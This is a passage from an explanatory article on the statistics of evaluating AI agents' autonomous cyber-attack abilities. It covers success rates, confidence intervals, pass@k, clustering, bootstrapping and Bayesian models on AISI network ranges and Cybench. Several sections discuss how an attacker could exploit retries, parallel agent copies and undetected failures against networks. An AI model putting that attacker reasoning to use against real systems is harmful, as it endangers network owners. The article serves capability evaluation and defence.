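| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
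| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually solves this range, but weaker evidence that it always does. Its pass^5, the chance of solving the range five times in a row, is 100% when estimated from the twelve results, but would be about 21.5% at the lower limit of 74% per attempt. Raising the lower limit to 95% would take 72 successes in a row, which would cost about $12,000 if the average attempt cost as much as the median one.

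The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for an attacker who needs only one success. Even with a 74% success rate per attempt, at least one of three attempts would succeed 98% of the time.

Sol's interval depends on how many times it failed, which neither Zorz nor Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. After five failures, Sol's success rate could still be as high as 52%, and after 12, the upper limit would be 26%. Comparing Sol with GPT-6.2 Astra takes far fewer attempts, because two failures against 12 successes would already be a significant difference. The test can therefore show that Astra is better at this range without showing that Sol cannot solve it. According to Thesis9, AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

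Both Astra models reached the maximum success count, so that metric can't distinguish them, but their times and costs differ. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 60% lower than the other's. The average cost per success could be considerably higher than these medians if a few attempts were slow.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest of twelve attempts, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. On average, only about one further attempt in 13 would be as fast, and a tester who made 50 attempts would probably record an even shorter time. An attacker could exploit this variation by running twelve copies of the agent at once and stopping when the first succeeds. The attacker would still pay for all twelve up to that point, which would come to about $600 if they all spent money at the same rate.

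GPT-6.2 Astra's results also help compare long attempts with restarts. Its median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit at that point would have stopped about half of the attempts before they succeeded. Two attempts under that limit would have a 75% chance of at least one success. AISI let the attempts continue, and all of them succeeded, although the slowest may have used more than twice the median.

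### How to count the interrupted attempt

AISI started twelve attempts with GPT-6 Astra, but a fault in the test infrastructure cut one short. That attempt's result is unknown, and how a tester counts it affects the three success measures very differently.

| Treatment of the interrupted attempt | Per-attempt success | 95% interval | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 100% | 72–100% | 100% | 100% |
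| Counted as a failure | 92% | 62–99.8% | 100% | 58% |

Pass@5 does not change, because with only one failure, every group of five attempts still contains a success. Pass^5 falls by 42 percentage points, because the interrupted attempt appears in 5/12 of the groups. The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do not differ significantly under either treatment of the interrupted attempt.

Thesis9 describes the fault as unrelated to the agent, which is a good reason to leave the attempt out when estimating ability. Leaving it out could still introduce some bias, because a random fault is more likely to hit a long attempt than a short one, and the agent may be struggling in a long attempt. If AISI had many such faults and left out every affected attempt, the remaining attempts would be faster on average than the full set, and perhaps more successful.

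Slow models are also more likely to hit a fault because their attempts run longer. GPT-6 Astra had one fault in eleven attempts, and their median length of 42.6 hours suggests about 470 hours of testing. At that rate, roughly 9% of its attempts would end in a fault, compared with about 3% for GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours. Counting faults as failures would give the faster model a lead of about 6 percentage points, even if both models solved the range in every attempt without a fault.

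It would also help to know how far the interrupted attempt had got. If the agent had gained most of the access it needed, it would probably have succeeded. If it had spent 80 hours without progress, a reader should hesitate before ignoring the attempt.

### An error shared by every attempt

AISI had intended the agents to start outside the company's internal network. Zorz, citing AISI's technical report, writes that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into outward-facing machines. The agents still had no login details, but AISI compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

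The interrupted attempt affected only one of the twelve results, but the misconfiguration affected all of them, so running more attempts would not reduce the misconfiguration's effect. Suppose an agent always reaches the goal when it starts inside, but gets in only half the time when it starts outside. Its true success rate on the intended test would be 50%, yet the test AISI ran would still produce 12 successes in 12 attempts. After 1,000 successes in a row, the exact confidence interval would run from 99.6% to 100%, which would be correct only for an agent that starts inside.

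The twelve successes are little evidence of how often the agents would have got in from outside. They might have managed it every time. Only a test from the intended starting point can show this. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will test an outside start and an existing foothold separately. The two results will also show which stage is harder, which a single success rate for the whole attack cannot do.

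Several deliberate choices also applied to every attempt. Zorz lists some that probably made the range easier:

- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for attacks and responding to them.

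Other choices may have made it harder. The agents had no internet access or human guidance, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might have improved their results. The net effect of these conditions is unpredictable, so the success rate describes the agents only under this combination.

Neither range has active defenders, which limits their use for judging an attacker who can retry. In The Last Ones, AISI did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, so the results, like those from CTF tasks, do not show how often a failed attempt would alert a defender. In the model of detection above, if each failure had a 10% chance of alerting the defender, an agent with a 74% success rate would succeed before detection 97% of the time. Even that figure assumes the agent goes undetected during the successful attempt, but Zero Energy attempts typically lasted many hours, which would give an active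 security team plenty of time to notice.

### From one range to other networks

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the purpose of Zero Energy is to test whether models can find and exploit a route in a network designed with security in mind. One clear success is enough to show that a model can. But a range, even a perfectly configured one, is only one network, so twelve attempts at it are closer to one observation than to twelve for estimating the share of similar networks an agent could break into.

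Repeating attempts on one company network does little to help a tester estimate an agent's average chance of success across networks. Suppose, for example, that the agent's chances on different networks are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so its average is 50%.

| Test | Total attempts | Typical error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| One range, ten attempts | 10 | 32 points |
| One range, unlimited attempts | Unlimited | 29 points |
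| Two ranges, five attempts at each | 10 | 24 points |
| Ten ranges, one attempt at each | 10 | 16 points |

Unlimited attempts at one range would reduce the error by only 3 points, while spreading the original ten attempts over ten ranges would halve it. The tester also cannot calculate the error from one range, because that requires knowing how much ranges differ.

The little evidence available suggests that the ranges differ a lot. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, although chance could also explain that gap. Because AISI has so few ranges, it treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those based on its larger suite of short tasks, and it leaves the ranges out of its time-horizon estimates.

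Zero Energy is small, has no real users or legacy systems, and runs entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Thesis9 notes that a smaller network has fewer ways in but also less for the agent to search through, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack.

The routes the agents took would help show whether the result applies to other networks. If all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes depended on the same weakness, fixing it might reduce the success rate from 100% to zero, and the result would apply mainly to networks with that weakness. If the agent found several independent routes, it would be more likely to succeed elsewhere. A tester could check this without building a new range, by closing the most-used route and running the agent again.

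Building ten ranges like Zero Energy would take a long time, since this one took AISI five months. Varying an existing range would be quicker. Testers could change which services the company runs, where the valuable data sits and which updates are missing, then make one or two attempts at each version. The gain would be smaller than in the table, because the versions would resemble one another more than ten unrelated companies do. But testers would still learn more about other networks from each of these attempts than from a thirteenth attempt at the original.

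## Confidence intervals for a small suite with repeated attempts

The exact interval covers the uncertainty from repeating a single task, such as one of AISI's ranges. A suite's score is an average over many tasks, and its margin of error depends on what the tester wants to estimate. A developer checking whether an update changed an agent needs the agent's average success on these particular tasks. A government judging how much a model could help attackers needs the model's average success on similar tasks outside the suite, because real targets will differ from the benchmark's tasks.

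An invented suite of 40 tasks shows how different the two margins can be. Agent A always solves 16 tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 12 half the time. Its per-attempt success is (16 + 6)/40, or 55%. Its pass@5 is 69%, because five attempts nearly always include a success on the tasks it solves half the time, and its pass^5 is 41%.

### Two standard errors for one score

A standard error is the typical distance between a score and the quantity it estimates. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the score. For N tasks with n attempts at each, the two standard errors are

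error for these tasks = √(v / (nN))

error for similar tasks = √((τ² + v/n) / N)

As before, v is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much attempts at the same task vary. The new term, τ², is the variance of p across tasks. In the invented suite, only the 12 coin-flip tasks contribute to v, so v = 12 × 0.25/40 = 0.075. The average of p² is 0.475, and subtracting the square of the average p, 0.55², gives τ² = 0.1725.

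| Attempts per task | Error for these tasks | Error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Ten attempts per task give a 95% interval of 52–58% for the success rate on these tasks and 42–68% for the rate on similar tasks. More attempts shrink only the v/n term, so the standard error for similar tasks cannot fall below 6.6 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt per question cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited attempts cut it by two-thirds. Agent A's variance can fall by only 30%, because it solves most of the tasks either every time or never.

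A tester has to estimate v and τ² from the results. For a task with c successes in n attempts, c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p), and its average over the tasks estimates v. This requires at least two attempts per task. The error for similar tasks is easier to estimate. The tester takes the variance of the tasks' observed success rates, divides it by N and takes the square root. The observed rates already include the noise from attempts, so the tester doesn't need to add a term for it. A single run is enough for this estimate. With 40 tasks and a score of 55%, the error is √(0.55 × 0.45/40), or 7.9 points.

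Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the error. Suppose that at temperature 0 Agent A always solved six of the coin-flip tasks and never solved the other six. Then v would be zero, but τ² would rise to 0.2475, and the error for similar tasks would be 7.9 points no matter how many attempts the tester made.

The formula for similar tasks assumes that the suite is a random sample from a large pool. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* calls this a modelling assumption and warns that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Cybench's tasks were chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, not drawn at random. Another suite built to the same plan would probably give a score closer to Cybench's than the formula suggests, but real targets could differ from both suites by much more. Neither error includes infrastructure faults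 that affect every attempt.

### Why 400 attempts are not 400 tasks

Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks make 400 results. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or 2.5 points. For the agent's success rate on these 40 tasks, the standard error is only 1.4 points, because differences in difficulty between tasks stay the same when the agent repeats the suite. The 2.5-point figure is much too small for the success rate on similar tasks, where the standard error is 6.7 points, because a tenth attempt at a task adds almost no information about other tasks.

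For estimating success on similar tasks, Agent A's 400 attempts give only as much information as one attempt at each of 55 different tasks. Pooling understates the standard error more as the number of attempts per task grows. With 100 attempts per task, the pooled standard error would be 0.8 points and the correct one 6.6. In the framework's example of 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts each, the pooled standard error is 2.5 points and the correct one 7.3.

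### Tasks from the same competition or author

Tasks can also resemble one another. Competition organisers have favourite topics and a usual level of difficulty, and an author may reuse a trick. Miller handles such groups with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It multiplies each task's distance from the overall average by that of every other task in its group, and adds these products to the usual variance:

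clustered error = √(SE² + (1/N²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs in the same group)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s is a task's score, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If tasks in a group tend to be easy or hard together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On a reading test with 588 passages and 9,622 questions, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

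The invented suite might come from four competitions with ten tasks each:

| Competition | Always solved | Half the time | Never solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 2 | 65% |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 6 | 25% |

The clustered error is 12.4 points, almost twice the 6.7 points we get if we treat the tasks as unrelated. Even this is too small, because four groups are far too few to measure how much competitions differ. With the usual corrections for so few groups, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 100%. A suite like this can't support a general claim about tasks from other competitions.

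The tester can instead make a narrower claim, about further tasks from these same four competitions. Differences between the competitions then no longer count as error, and the error falls to about 5.5 points. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) make this choice in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, for a benchmark built on 15 simulated phone apps. They treat the apps as fixed because they picked them deliberately, so their intervals don't cover other apps. Either choice is defensible if the tester states which one they made.

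The right group is not always the competition. For SRE-Bench, the tester should group tasks by the program they come from.

### The dispute over normal approximations

Miller's intervals, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that suites with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small to rely on it. They drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests.

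Two recommended alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, are usually narrower than the exact interval. The 95% Wilson interval contains every success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate rather than the observed one. A Bayesian interval combines the test results with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test.

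For one attempt at each of 40 tasks, the methods compare as follows:

| Tasks solved | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 40–70% | 40–69% | 38–71% |
| 38 | 88–102% | 83–99% | 83–99% |
| 40 | 100–100% | 91–100% | 91–100% |

The choice of interval hardly matters for a middling score like Agent A's, but it matters a great deal near 0% or 100%, where the normal interval can include impossible values or have zero width. Leading models now score near 100% on Cybench, so this problem applies to current results. It is worse for intervals on single tasks. In simulations based on D'Oro and colleagues' phone benchmark, the normal interval from three attempts contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it about 95% of the time.

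The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller offers the formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody knows in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

Their evidence for Bayesian intervals is weaker than it looks, because the main simulations drew the true success rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees that its coverage is right on average. When they changed the distribution of true rates, the Bayesian intervals were generally still at least as good as the normal ones.

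The Wilson interval needs a count of successes, but with ten attempts per task, each task's score is a fraction. One workaround is to enter the equivalent number of independent attempts, which is 55 for Agent A. This gives an interval of 42–67%, almost the same as the normal interval.

### Resampling whole tasks

Bootstrapping, the resampling method that OpenAI applies to attempts, can also account for the choice of tasks. For each resample, the tester draws 40 tasks from the suite at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps all ten results for each task drawn. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) follows this procedure with 5,000 resamples, keeping the results of every model and repeat for each sampled task.

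The same procedure works for pass@5, pass^5 or any other measure, but the result depends on what the tester resamples. For Agent A, resampling whole tasks gives an error of about 6.7 points. Resampling only the attempts within each task gives 1.3 points, which is roughly the error in its score on these particular tasks. In one of D'Oro and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals from resampling attempts alone contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the app settings as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too raised it to 95%.

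Some testers resample the tasks and also the attempts within each task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this two-stage method as more conservative than keeping each group's results intact. A task's observed success rate already includes noise from its attempts, and resampling the attempts adds some of that noise again. The effect is small for Agent A, whose error rises from 6.7 to 6.8 points.

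The order of the draws matters more. *GraSP* (2026), a study of agents that combine reusable skills, draws three runs and then draws tasks within each run. The description suggests that it draws the tasks separately for each run, even though all three runs share the same tasks. A hard task drawn for one run may then be missing from the next, so the differences between tasks partly average out. With three attempts at each of Agent A's 40 tasks, this procedure would give an error of 5.0 points instead of 7.0.

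Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling, like the normal approximation, gives intervals that are too narrow for small suites. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against resampling for fewer than 100 items, based on separate simulations. Arawjo's software, evalstats, doesn't calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it can't be used on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which has ten scenarios.

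### Hierarchical models and their priors

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the success probabilities of all tasks together, treating them as draws from a shared distribution whose shape it also estimates. Each task's estimate then combines its own results with those of the other tasks, which is called partial pooling. The fewer attempts a task has, the more the other tasks influence its estimate.

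Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present AISI's software for such models in *HiBayES*. They argue that Miller's methods need 20 to 30 results per group, which expensive agent tests often can't provide. They applied HiBayES to 165 tasks for general-purpose assistants, with ten repeats per task and model. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so a single-peaked distribution of success rates fitted badly. They instead used a beta distribution, which can concentrate near both 0 and 1. Buran and Čadek likewise found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that a beta-based model fitted repeated results much better on a maths contest and a tool-use benchmark.

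A beta distribution with parameters 0.24 and 0.20 has the same average and spread as Agent A's success probabilities. The table compares single-task estimates that use this distribution as the prior with estimates that use a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the test.

| Result on one task | Observed rate | Shared distribution | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 10% | 25% |
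| 0 of 10 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 98% | 92% |

The shared distribution gives more sensible results here, because many tasks in the rest of the suite are all-or-nothing. The difference is larger for pass@5. Under a flat prior, each of the 12 tasks that Agent A never solved gets a pass@5 of 31%, and the suite's score rises to 78%, compared with 71% under the shared distribution and a true figure of 69%. A prior that looks neutral for one attempt can therefore considerably overstate what an attacker gains from retrying.

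*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with resampling on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved only a quarter as much under the hierarchical models as under resampling of whole groups. This stability is useful when attempts are expensive, but a strong prior keeps an estimate stable even if the prior is wrong. Testers who use these models should publish the prior and show how the result changes under another reasonable one.

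### The variance of pass@k

The groups of k attempts behind the standard pass@k estimate overlap, so they don't provide independent evidence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the exact variance for one task by counting how many attempts two groups share:

variance = sum over r from 1 to k of P(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

P(r) = C(k, r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)

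P(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Two such groups contain 2k − r different attempts, so the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^(2k−r). If the groups had no attempts in common, it would be (1 − p)^(2k). The bracketed term is the difference between these two probabilities, and it grows with r. Replacing 1 − p with p gives the variance of pass^k.

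On average, two groups share k²/n attempts, so the estimate is noisiest when n equals k. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for two tasks.

| Task and measure | n = k | n = 2k | n = 4k |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50%, pass@5 | 17 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| p = 10%, pass@10 | 48 points | 29 points | 19 points |

The hard task is much noisier because its true pass@10 is 65%, so ten attempts often produce no success. Averaging over the suite reduces this noise. With 40 such tasks and ten attempts at each, the standard error of their average pass@10 would be 7.5 points, and 20 attempts at each would reduce it to 4.6. Anthropic's pass@30 is calculated from 30 attempts, so n = k, and it would be noisy for any model that rarely solves some of the tasks.

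Agent A has no tasks of this kind, so its pass@5 is quite precise for the suite itself. With ten attempts per task, its three scores have these errors:

| Measure | Score | Error for these tasks | Error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 55% | 1.4 points | 6.7 points |
| pass@5 | 69% | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| pass^5 | 41% | 0.6 | 7.7 |

The formula needs the true p, which the tester has to replace with the observed rate. If all attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, the calculated variance is then zero, even though the true p may well lie between 0 and 1.

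### Scores of 0% and 100%

The same problem affects a whole suite if an agent succeeds on every attempt. The standard errors are zero, and every resampled suite also scores 100%. The exact method still works, but the tester has to choose whether to count attempts or tasks. If an agent succeeds on all 400 attempts at 40 tasks, counting attempts gives a 95% interval with a lower limit of 99.1% for its average success rate on those tasks. For its success rate on similar tasks, the safe choice is to count the 40 tasks, which gives a lower limit of 91%. For an agent that never succeeds, the corresponding upper limits are 0.9% and 9%.

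Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on 35 Cybench tasks is compatible with an average score as low as 90% on similar tasks. If tasks from the same competition resemble one another, the average could be even lower.

A Bayesian model avoids a zero-width interval through its prior. With a flat prior on the average, 40 solved tasks out of 40 also give a lower limit of 91%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes a similar fix for resampling. It adds an invented member to the data so that some resampled sets include it. The width of the interval then depends partly on the invented results.

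### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose Agent B always solves the same 16 tasks as Agent A, never solves the same 12, and solves the other 12 in 75% of attempts instead of 50%. Agent B then scores 62.5%, which is 7.5 points more than Agent A. With ten attempts per task, each score has a standard error of about 6.7 points as an estimate of the agent's success rate on similar tasks. Combining the two errors as if the agents had faced different tasks gives a standard error of 9.5 points for the lead, so by that calculation the lead could easily be due to chance.

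The agents faced the same tasks, though, and a suite that happens to contain many hard tasks lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores task by task and calculating the standard error of the differences:

paired error = √(variance of the task differences / N)

For Agents A and B this is 2.6 points, so the lead is almost three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

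Pairing doesn't always reduce the error. Agent C also scores 62.5%, but it always solves the 12 tasks Agent A never solves, never solves 9 of the tasks Agent A always solves, and matches Agent A on the rest.

| Compared with Agent A | Lead | Unpaired error | Paired error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent B | 7.5 points | 9.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Agent C | 7.5 points | 9.3 points | 11.6 points |

Agent C has different strengths, so another set of tasks could easily reverse the ranking. Readers couldn't see this from the three published averages, which is a good reason to publish results for each task.

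*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares a Qwen model before and after further training. The model's score on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The error on that gain is 4.5 points if the two tests are treated as unrelated, but 1.2 points if they are treated as paired. Over the whole benchmark, the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 or pass@20, so the training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

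Pass/fail results on a small suite also cause problems when comparing agents. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of paired differences, only the Bayesian intervals had the right coverage on small tests. Arawjo also prefers paired comparisons, but found that an existing Bayesian method for paired pass/fail results gets worse beyond about 125 items. A simple check that doesn't assume a normal distribution is to count which agent does better on the tasks where they differ. If Agent B does better on 10 of 12 such tasks, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in either direction only 4% of the time.

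Luettgau and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' intervals instead. They treat two agents as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This rule is unsafe for small suites, because they give wide intervals that can contain another agent's interval even when the two success rates are far apart. For example, an interval of 30–80% contains one of 45–55%, but the agents could still differ by 25 points or more.

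Ho's Stanford student project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, illustrates how model rankings can change with the target. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 planted weaknesses in a business website, and Claude Haiku found 7. In a simulated water plant, Codex Mini found 2 of 10 and Haiku found 8. Each model ran only once per scenario, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Ho concludes that the benchmark needs more scenarios.

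### More tasks or more attempts

In Miller's planning formula, a true difference must be at least 2.8 times the paired error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% level. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one to ten attempts per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, a 40-task suite with ten attempts per task could detect only differences of at least about 17 points. Agents A and B are easier to tell apart because the same tasks are hard for both. The smallest detectable lead would be 17 points with one attempt per task and 7 points with ten.

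If the purpose is to estimate one agent's success on similar tasks and new tasks cost nothing, the best plan is one attempt at each of as many tasks as possible. For 400 attempts and the same mix of tasks as before, the errors are:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 6.7 |

The top row shows 2.5 points, the same figure that pooling wrongly gave for 40 tasks. It is correct only when each of the 400 attempts is at a different task.

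New tasks do cost money, since someone has to write and check them. The framework leaves the division of a budget to future work, but its variance formula leads to a simple rule:

best number of attempts per task = √((cost of a new task / cost of an attempt) × (v / τ²))

If a new task costs $1,000 and an attempt costs $10, about seven attempts per task is best for Agent A's mix of tasks. The exact number matters little, since with a budget of $44,000, anything from two to 20 attempts per task gives an error between 6.7 and 7.0 points. If the tasks already exist, the tester should run all of them before repeating any. When tasks come in groups, a task from a new competition or author adds more information than another task from one already in the suite.

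Comparing similar agents requires more attempts per task. For Agents A and B, most of the variation in task difficulty cancels out, so most of the remaining noise comes from variation between attempts. At the same prices, the best number is about 22 attempts per task for each agent.

A tester who cares only about the existing suite can concentrate attempts on tasks with mixed results. If Agent A's 400 attempts all went to its 12 coin-flip tasks, the error from these tasks would fall from 1.4 points to 0.75. But the tester doesn't know beforehand which tasks those are, and a short first round can mislead. A task with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts in a first round. A tester who stopped there would record the task as impossible, although an attacker who kept trying would probably solve it.
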